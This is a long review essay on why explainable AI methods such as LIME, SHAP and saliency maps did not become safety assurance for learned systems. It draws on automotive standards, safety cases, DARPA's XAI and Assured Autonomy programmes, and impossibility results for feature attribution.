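# Why Explainable AI Research Did Not Become Safety Assurance for Learned Systems

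## What explainable AI promised and what safety assurance requires

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on giving the people who use or oversee a learned system reasons for its outputs. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model trained on data. Early AI programs worked by explicit logic and could print the steps behind a conclusion. Neural networks don't produce such a trace, and research on explaining them grew quickly as they spread, especially between 2016 and 2021. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran an XAI programme from 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that its goal was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

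Safety assurance is an older, separate discipline. The term means justified confidence, open to outside scrutiny, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have long sought it for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. When learned systems began to enter cars and hospitals, explainable AI and safety assurance seemed to face the same problem, because nobody can read a neural network. Explanations were meant to make networks readable, so they should also have helped show that networks were safe. This natural inference has several steps, each of which is an empirical question.

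### Why nobody can review a trained network like ordinary code

Software for cars follows ISO 26262, an international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Engineers list the hazards, derive safety goals from them, refine the goals into software requirements, then design and write the code, checking each stage against the one before. A reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves, or look for the lines that meet a given requirement.

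A trained network breaks this thread at both ends. One break is at the specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People can state fragments of one (a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall), but they mostly learn the category from examples, as the network does. The examples cannot replace a specification, because a specification also covers inputs that nobody has collected. A training set is finite and may not even represent the streets where the car will drive.

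The other problem is that the implementation consists of numerical weights. A reviewer can open the file, but no weight corresponds to a requirement. In inspections and walkthroughs, colleagues read code step by step looking for mistakes, but they cannot find mistakes this way in a list of weights. Losing these reviews matters because, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, someone reviewing a readable pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic even without a specification, since everyone is an expert on pedestrians.

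Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply if either the specification or a readable implementation were missing, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 26% of verification methods and 97% of testing methods still apply. The scores depend on the two researchers' own judgement of what applies, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap between verification and testing does. Opacity rules out most of what engineers do by reading the system but almost nothing of what they do by running it. The loss of verification methods is the best engineering argument for XAI, but the testing result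 suggests that engineers had an alternative.

Aviation has the same difficulty. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that aviation's software rules assume requirements can be traced to code and code back to requirements, but a network has no low-level design to trace. It partly blames non-determinism, which seems doubtful because a network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same input. The missing piece is a link from requirements to weights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still treats the mismatch between data-driven development and aviation's document-centred process as a recurring challenge.

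### Explanations made after training

Most XAI work responded with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The best-known methods, feature attributions, score how much each input feature (a word, a symptom, a patch of pixels) contributed to one output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, with random words deleted or image patches greyed out, and records the original model's output for each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how much g disagrees with the original model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω measures the complexity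 of g. If a model predicts flu, LIME might show a doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. SHAP starts from a base value, which is the model's average prediction when none of the features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes can depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders, a rule it takes from the Shapley value in game theory. The scores sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the base value. If the base value is 20% and the prediction for one patient is 70%, the scores for that patient's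 features add up to 50 percentage points.

On images, a feature attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels are those that matter most. In the original version, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), a pixel's brightness is the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which measures how much a tiny change to the pixel would alter the score for "dog", for example. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% error with a network trained without location labels. The winner, which was trained on locations, got 29.9%.

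The alternative is a model designed so that people can read its computation directly, without a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 factors. A list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well, and a judge can check it by eye.

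Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must fall short on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation gets something about the model wrong. It may misdescribe the computation even when it predicts the outputs well. For example, since criminal history correlates with race, an explanation that cites race could closely track a model that never uses race. Saliency maps also show only where the relevant pixels in an image lie, not what the network does with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on a single photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

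This argument has limits. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that complete faithfulness is usually impossible, and aimed only for accuracy near one input. An approximation can still be useful if its errors are known. The case for readable models is also strongest when the data come as a table of meaningful columns. Rudin thinks vision models can be made partly readable too, but nobody has a pedestrian detector as simple as a list of three rules. For camera images, most people had only post-hoc methods.

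### Appropriate reliance and over-reliance

The promise of XAI was about people's decisions, so its success depends on what people do with the advice they get. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, behaviour that an observer can count. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a similar definition of appropriate reliance as common, but warns that the literature has not defined the term well. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but the constructs were still fragmented.

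The distinction between reliance and appropriate reliance matters for safety. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will pass on all of its mistakes. An explanation that makes people more trusting may therefore raise their average score without helping them catch any errors.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers set out safety assurance in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and other industries adopted it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe safety cases as the emerging consensus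 for learned systems too. A safety case contains a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to skip the argument, as in one safety case for a frontier AI model that Feakins and colleagues criticise for placing evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it suffices.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) works through a full example of safety assurance for a pedestrian detector in an emergency brake, though only in a simulator. The brake, SMIRK, combines a radar, a camera and a neural network. Two things can go wrong: the network misses a pedestrian, or the car brakes hard for something that isn't one.

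- **Claim.** The network recognises pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. The claim holds for one environment only, a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at 70 km/h or less, with at most one pedestrian.
- **Argument.** The team turned the claim into limits that someone can check, such as detecting at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and raising no more than one false alarm per thousand images, and gave reasons for the limits. A miss in one frame matters little when the camera delivers ten frames a second, for instance, so a further requirement restricts repeated misses.
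- **Evidence.** This includes results on about 209,000 simulated images, showing pedestrian figures (a child among them) that the developers had kept out of training.

The network alone detected 96.1% of pedestrians within 80 metres but raised about two false alarms per thousand images, twice the limit. This confirmed the need for the second network in SMIRK's design, which rejects images unlike the training data. With both networks running, false alarms fell to 0.15 per thousand. Detection also fell, to 94.4%, and the miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under its limit of 7%. A reviewer may well think the 7% limit is too generous, or object that the simulation has no rain, but can see which premise to dispute.

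Neither of SMIRK's networks explains its outputs, and its safety case, which has 34 pieces of documentation, doesn't use such explanations. However, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes evidence that explains a model's behaviour among the types a safety case can use, along with test results, comparisons with a baseline, expert judgement and operating data.

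### From one explained output to a safe system

Suppose an engineer draws a saliency map for one of SMIRK's frames and finds the bright pixels on the pedestrian. This is mildly reassuring about that frame, but it doesn't show how SMIRK will handle the next frame, the child at 70 metres or the traffic cone. Nobody would read the map in the car either, because SMIRK has no driver interface and less than four seconds to act. An explanation usually concerns one output and helps one person, whereas a safety claim must cover every situation in a stated environment and convince a sceptical reviewer who didn't help build the system.

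Ribeiro and colleagues saw part of this gap. They distinguished trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and proposed showing people a well-chosen set of explained predictions to help them decide whether to trust the model. One good example was a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94% on held-out data, but LIME revealed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host", a defect that the accuracy figure did not show.

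Explanations and tests both cover only a sample of cases, but a test sample can support a measurable claim about the rest. If engineers draw test inputs in the proportions that the system will meet in use, they can estimate what Dong and colleagues call the probability of misclassification per random input, with a confidence bound, and compare it with a limit. A set of explanations that someone judged sensible does not yet yield such an estimate.

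Explanation could still have produced safety by way of the user. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the method that SMIRK followed, leave room for this. A person may provide oversight or a fallback when the model fails, and the safety requirements should reflect that contribution, along with automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. In cancer screening, how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the output belongs in the safety case. If explanations made that clinician better at catching mistakes, the safety case could take credit for it. For that to work, four things have to hold, and researchers can test each of them:

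1. The explanation is faithful. Change the features it ranks highest and see whether the model's output moves as the scores imply.
2. The user understands it. Ask users to predict what the model will do with a new input.
3. The user then catches errors. Give people wrong advice, with and without explanations, and count how often they reject it.
4. Users catch enough errors. Compare the failures that remain with the limit in the safety case.

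The chain is a little too strict as a description of how people behave. A clinician may catch an error using medical knowledge alone, and even a misleading explanation may prompt a useful second look. But in those cases the benefit comes from the clinician's knowledge or from the pause, and a simpler prompt might work as well. The chain also applies to a developer who studies explanations before release, except that the developer is looking for defects rather than single errors.

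A recent experiment shows why error-catching should be measured separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that people had become better at spotting bad advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

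Whether users catch enough of a model's errors depends partly on how often they overturn its right answers. If the model gets a share e of cases wrong, and the user corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly overturns a share r of the right answers, the two together fail in e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r of cases. For example, if the model errs in 5% of cases and the user corrects 40% of those errors but overturns 2% of the right answers, the failure rate is 3.0% plus 1.9%, or 4.9%, compared with 5% for the model alone.

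## Programme reports and reviews of the explainable AI field

Calls for proposals, budget requests and slide decks are good evidence of what funders wanted, when they wanted it and how much they paid for it. Only experiments can settle whether explanations work, and the people who write programme documents usually have a programme to defend. But the documents are enough to check whether safety assurance started out relying on explanation and later moved away from it, as people easily assume.

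### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is aimed at people who have to rely on what an AI system decides, recommends or does. Its main example is an intelligence analyst who works with software that flags items in a mass of video and text. Many of the flags are false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which ones deserve more work. A second example is a test operator who tries out a new autonomous vehicle and must decide which missions to give it.

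Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built learned systems that could explain themselves, a twelfth at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. Not all of the eleven added explanations to finished networks; DARPA had also asked for networks that learn explainable features during training and for models that people can read directly. For explanations of a finished black box, it cited LIME, which was already available.

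Gunning and Aha describe a sensible plan for experiments in which people would do a task with explanations, without them, with only partial explanations, and with an ordinary state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. The comparison with the ordinary system matters because a model built to be explainable may predict less accurately. Its explanations could then help users but might only make up for the lost accuracy.

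Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, listed what the evaluator might measure: users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately. Identifying and correcting errors came last, labelled "extra credit". For safety this order is backwards, but DARPA chose it because it thought that letting users correct a system's mistakes was beyond most machine learning of the time.

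The programme departed from this plan before it ended in 2021, and the changes limit what can be learned from it. Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek (2021), who between them managed, advised and evaluated the programme, describe these changes in a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*.

The biggest change concerned the test problems. In the second phase, all the teams were going to face common problems set by the evaluator, and DARPA had asked bidders for general problems to "avoid having a unique, tailored problem for each research project". According to the retrospective, it "quickly became clear" that a variety of problems would be more valuable. The change may not have been quick, since DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a budget request from March 2019, still included government-selected problems in the plan for the following year. The teams worked on problems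 ranging from the strategy game StarCraft II to cooking videos. Variety is useful because a doctor and a drone operator need different explanations, but without common problems nobody can compare one team's method with another's.

DARPA also gave up on a computational model of explanation. The psychology team was due to deliver, after two years, a program that predicted how effective a given explanation would be, so that developers could screen explanations without running a new experiment each time. The managers concluded that this was "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation might change a user's mental picture of a system, and how that change might affect the user's performance and trust. These models helped researchers design experiments but could not replace the experiments.

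For the final year, Vorm's evaluation team added an "explanation scoring system". The system scored the design of user studies, including their tasks, participants, hypotheses and analysis, so its name is a little misleading. A high score meant that a team had designed a sound experiment, regardless of its results.

### What the programme reported

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide presentation by Turek, researchers guided 1,900 participants through the experiment, while 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most participants worked under conditions unlike those of the analysts and test operators in DARPA's call.

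The same presentation lists the main takeaways. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

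Only the finding about wrong AI outputs bears on safety. If it holds up, explanations help reduce over-reliance, and developers could take credit for them in a safety case. But Turek's slide gives no effect sizes, and the one report it cites dates from May 2019 and covers only the first phase, so much of the list probably rests on a fraction of the 12,700 participants. The finding also appears to conflict with the 2026 experiment on natural-language explanations described earlier, in which participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations as without. Either result could be right for its own task and users, and a bullet point on a slide gives too little detail to decide between them.

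The other takeaways are even weaker evidence. A preference for explanations shows only that people like them, and greater trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. Turek also describes a study in which radiologists could predict an algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. That suggests they understood the algorithm, which is necessary to catch its errors, but they could have correctly predicted a wrong answer and still accepted it.

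In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues were most confident that careful user studies are essential for judging explanations. They saw no universal solution to explainability and wanted better-established measures of whether an explanation works. They had every reason to advertise success, which makes these fairly modest conclusions believable.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA was meanwhile funding a different approach to the opacity of learned systems. In August 2017 it announced Assured Autonomy, a programme building on progress in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system (DARPA, 2017). In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for bidders, the programme manager Neema (2017) states that engineers can already provide safety assurance for an electronic brake operated by a driver, but not when a camera, a neural network and an adaptive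 controller decide whether to brake.

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls the programme's remedy continual assurance. Engineers assemble provisional evidence of safety at design time, then keep checking and updating it while the system operates. Neema called the design-time evidence "conditional". A proof or a simulation result may hold only if, say, the camera images resemble the training data. Software monitors therefore check such conditions during operation and can trigger a safe response when one fails. The monitors' results also feed into an assurance case, or safety case, which is updated along with the evidence. Neema's illustrative targets included monitors that use no more than 10% of the system's computing resources and a thousandfold cut in the number of physical trials.

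*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), which the programme funded, works through the example of an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network with more than two million parameters estimates from wing-camera images how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to steer. The assurance claim is that the true distance stays under two metres.

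The three researchers built a statistical model that combines the current image, the network's recent estimates, the aircraft's likely previous position and an alarm for images unlike the training data. The model divides the width of the runway into nine bands and gives a probability for each. Adding the probabilities for the seven bands within two metres of the centreline gives Pr(|distance| < 2 m), a single number for the assurance case. The aircraft can also use this number while taxiing, for example to respond when confidence drops.

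It is enough to know how far off the network's estimates tend to be, without knowing why it produced a particular one. The example also has weaknesses, since the data came from a flight simulator and the claim leaves out obstacles on the runway. A reviewer can see both limits and ask for more evidence on them, but would find it much harder to say what a saliency map of the runway left out.

By January 2020, teams had tried the programme's tools on a small aircraft, an off-road military vehicle and an undersea vehicle. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the monitors on the aircraft detected an obstacle and triggered a route around it, and they stopped the aircraft when the camera feed became noisy or obscured. This funder's announcement contains no failure rates, so it deserves the same caution as the slides on explainable AI. Neema said then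 that important work remained before real-world deployment.

### Did assurance move away from explanation?

The dates don't fit the idea that assurance moved from explanations to something else. If it had, we would expect someone at DARPA to have tried to assure systems with explanations and found them inadequate before turning to another approach.

| | Explainable AI | Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
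| Announcement | August 2016 | August 2017 |
| Planned research period | 2017 to 2021 | 2018 to 2022 |
| Programme manager at launch | David Gunning | Sandeep Neema |
| Intended result | Users who understand a system and trust it appropriately | Evidence of safety, updated during operation |
| Budget for fiscal 2018, 2019 and 2020 | $17.4m, $18.8m, $26.1m | $15.7m, $17.5m, $25.6m |

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy three months after the explainable AI (XAI) teams had started work and more than a year before their first formal evaluations in the autumn of 2018, so it could not have been a response to disappointing evaluation results. The two programmes' budgets also rose together, at least up to the 2020 figures, which are requests. The end of the XAI programme in 2021 does not look like a cancellation, because DARPA had scheduled it in the original call.

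The assurance and explanation programmes were largely separate efforts by different institutions. Boeing, Vanderbilt University and HRL Laboratories, for example, worked on assurance, while Rutgers and the Palo Alto Research Center worked on explanation. But the University of California, Berkeley and the research institute SRI had teams in both programmes, though these teams may not have shared researchers. SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* describes its part in the assurance work. Gunning and Neema also worked in the same DARPA office, so the people in each programme probably knew about the other.

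One office funded two programmes at the same time in response to the same concern, one for the people who would use learned systems and the other for the engineers who would vouch for them. The programmes were still separate in May 2022, when the U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) listed William Martin as project lead and its *XAI* (2022) listed Matt Turek.

Outsiders who surveyed assurance methods made a similar distinction. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes Assured Autonomy as a combination of formal methods at design time and monitoring at run time. It calls explanations of why a model fails valuable, but only in passing, alongside ways for a system to fail gracefully.

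Nothing in DARPA's plans suggests that assurance ever relied on explanation, which it must have done to have later moved away from it. Neema started in 2017 from the assurance case, an established practice unrelated to explaining neural networks. But DARPA is only one funder, and some car makers, hospitals or regulators may have relied on explanations and then given up on them without these records showing it.

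### Reviews of the field and the call for verification

Some researchers who reviewed the XAI literature came to want a change of direction. Hoffman, whose essays had set out methods for DARPA's psychology team, made one of the more systematic criticisms. Hoffman selected 34 systems from 165 articles, all published between 2019 and 2021 and able to generate explanations, and sorted them by the depth of those explanations. The shallowest systems show surface features of the input, or examples of their successes and failures. Deeper ones describe the AI's reasoning or diagnose why it fails. The deepest let users explore the system and adapt it interactively. Most of the 34 systems were towards the shallow end.

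The classification is good evidence of what developers chose to build. It is weaker evidence of whether deeper explanations would have worked, because the order of its levels comes from cognitive theory and it doesn't measure how well anyone used the systems. A person plausibly learns more by probing a model than by looking at a heat map, but probing also takes time and mental effort, and Turek listed mental effort as a problem.

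Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with contributors from universities and from companies including IBM, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. They conclude that post-hoc explanation for end users is flawed in practice and paradoxical in principle. A detailed explanation of a large network may be faithful, but users can't follow it, and simplifying it for them leaves out or misstates what the network does. They want researchers to stop trying to resolve this paradox and concentrate on verification.

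Afroogh and colleagues use "verification" to mean that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, following agreed protocols, and then certify it for use. They do not mean mathematical proof. Their model is medicine, where doctors have prescribed acetaminophen for decades because clinical testing showed that it works, although they don't fully understand how. Afroogh and colleagues still want scientists to study the internals of networks, but they don't think users should have to wait for the results.

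The comparison with medicine is persuasive up to a point. Evidence about outcomes can justify using something that nobody fully understands, and SMIRK's safety case already relied on such evidence. But a drug is the same molecule in every hospital, while developers retrain models and users apply them to new populations, so a certificate could quickly go out of date. Assured Autonomy's monitors were an attempt to deal with this problem. The position paper's case against relying on explanations is stronger than its case that expert certification would be reliable.

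The argument against explanation also has weaknesses. Afroogh and colleagues build an argument like Rudin's into their definition of explainable AI, which covers only explanatory models that are unfaithful or whose faithfulness is unknown. Part of the paradox is therefore true by definition, and the paradox doesn't rule out approximations with known errors. They also treat users' trust as the field's main objective, whereas DARPA asked for appropriate trust. An explanation that makes people trust a bad system less has succeeded, as Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge at one point.

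Defenders of XAI can fairly reply that its critics are holding it to a standard it never adopted, because explanations were meant for using and debugging systems, not certifying them. DARPA aimed at end users and funded assurance separately. Debugging has also been one of the field's better results. Afroogh and colleagues themselves accept that the tools have mostly benefited developers, even though users were the intended audience. Turek reports that a person with an XAI tool detected deliberately sabotaged image classifiers better than the automated systems of September 2020 did. In another project, software used explanation methods to check whether a classifier was relying on the right evidence, which raised the classifier's accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

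DARPA expected explanations to inform decisions about whether a system was fit for use, although it did not set out a plan for certifying systems with them. DARPA said in its call that test operators would need explanations to determine how and when to use autonomous systems, including in situations outside the original design. One of the eleven projects, at Oregon State University, had "acceptance testing" in its title and an interface designed for test pilots, although the team demonstrated the idea in a strategy game. In its 2019 budget justification for the programme, DARPA argued that AI systems must be able to explain themselves before developers, users and senior leaders would "feel confident enough to deploy" them. By 2021 Turek was presenting a timeline that included acceptance testing and regulatory review, with regulators among the intended users.

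## Mathematical and computational tests of explanation methods

People who hoped to use explanations in acceptance testing assumed that the explanations accurately describe the model. Researchers can check this assumption without user studies, either by proving mathematically how an explanation method must behave or by training a network to rely on known features and testing whether the method identifies them.

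### What a Shapley value measures

SHAP has the strongest mathematical credentials of the feature attribution methods, because its scores are Shapley values. If F is the full set of features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the prediction to expect from knowing only the features in S, so the bracket measures how much learning feature i changes that expectation. The fraction is the weight of S, and comes from counting the orders in which exactly the features in S precede i. With two features, each fraction is one half. With thirty, the sum has more than 500 million terms, so software usually estimates it by sampling.

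Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a family of methods that includes LIME, only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four: the scores follow SHAP's adding-up rule; features that contribute identically get identical scores; a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero; and when a model is the sum of two simpler ones, its scores are the sums of theirs. These are sensible rules for dividing a total among features, but they don't establish what a reader may conclude from a feature's share.

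For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b with independent features, the Shapley formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). Learning xᵢ replaces its average with its actual value, which changes the prediction by the same amount whatever order the features are learned in. If a model adds half a point of risk per year of age and the average patient is 60, a 70-year-old's age gets a score of 5 points. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this form and derives a different v(S) for dependent features. SHAP's usual approximation still assumes independence because this makes the calculation much easier.

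### A faithful score for an irrelevant feature

Suppose a model has to recover a signal z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor reads x₁ = z + d, where d is a disturbance that averages zero and is independent of z. Another sensor reads only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. On its own it carries no information about z, but it helps the model by cancelling the disturbance in x₁.

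When z = 1 and d = 3, x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3. The linear formula gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3. The scores correctly add up to 1, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average prediction of 0. The explanation is also faithful, because raising x₂ by one while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by one. But x₂ is unrelated to z, so a reader who takes the −3 as evidence against z = 1 is mistaken. In the physical world, a stronger disturbance would raise both readings and leave the output unchanged.

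Suppressors are probably common. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a large score for age might conclude that age causes the disease, or reject a good model for relying on something irrelevant. Similarly, a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature.

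Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed a more general version of the example with correlated noise in both features. LIME, two versions of SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change that would flip the decision. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Four methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and all four used the correlations in the training data as well as the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reported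 simulations with 64 features in which most methods also highlighted suppressors.

These results depend on how importance is defined. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, but an engineer who wants to know which inputs the software reads would want x₂ on the list. SHAP is therefore not wrong about the model, but its scores cover less than most readers will want to know. The usual test of faithfulness removes a feature and checks whether the predictions get worse. Removing x₂ does make them worse, so the test cannot reveal that x₂ has no statistical association with the target.

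### The impossibility theorem

A reader who asks only about the model can also go wrong. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered someone who wants to know how a model behaves near one input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. This person sees only the feature's score. Call *specificity* the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the person identifies it correctly, and *sensitivity* the same for the second behaviour. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, and for all of them

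specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

An explanation method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For methods that do, no rule for interpreting a score is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

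The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of possible models is flexible enough to include models that show the behaviour in question near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks of the common ReLU type, which are themselves piecewise linear, meet the second assumption.

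A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose half the baseline applicants earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000, and the applicant in question earns $50,000. Model A approves loans with a probability of 30% at $20,000, 60% at $50,000 and 50% at $80,000, and its curve is rising at $50,000. Model B's probabilities are 50%, 60% and 30%, and its curve is falling at $50,000. Both models average 40% over the baseline, so income gets a score of +20 percentage points in each. But a small pay rise would increase the applicant's probability of approval under A and reduce it under B. The score combines the model's behaviour near the applicant's income with its behaviour far away, and a reader cannot separate the two from the score alone.

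This worst-case result covers every model that a network could represent, and training might never produce the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image test is a little harsh, because it treated single pixels as features, while people read saliency maps by region.

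Bilodeau and colleagues note that the scores do recover a model's behaviour if the model is linear, and that the gradient reliably answers questions about tiny changes. For other cases, someone can run the model on many altered inputs. For example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels, such as a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%. This catches over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for a whole image. The method is also a test rather than an explanation, and someone who can do that many runs doesn't need the attribution.

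*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, but it also has a positive result for scores given to whole groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, or nearly duplicate one another. Two equally accurate models may rely on different copies of a feature, so a faithful ranking must order the copies differently for each model. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, and a complete ranking cannot avoid the conflict by ranking the copies as tied. The core proof takes four lines, and its authors have checked it in Lean, a computer proof system. An engineer can get a stable ranking by averaging over many retrained models, but the average may not describe the model in the product.

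### Explanations that carry a proof

Logic-based methods produce abductive explanations instead of scores. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines these as minimal sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction. If those features keep their current values, the network will return the same class whatever values the others take within stated bounds. For example, if income and debt form an abductive explanation for a refused loan, then no change to the applicant's age or postcode within those bounds would have led to approval.

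The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a solver (a program that either finds a solution to a set of constraints or proves that none exists) looks for an input that matches the features still fixed but gets a different class. If it finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free. Trying the features in another order may give a different explanation, and both can be valid. An abductive explanation that leaves out age therefore doesn't show that the model ignores age.

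The proofs take a lot of computation. Each call to the solver is a verification query, a problem that *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes as NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all such queries. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image needs about 1,024 queries, one per pixel. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation by proving the explanation on a smaller, abstract version of the network. The resulting explanation includes too many features, so the algorithm removes some as it makes the abstract network more detailed.

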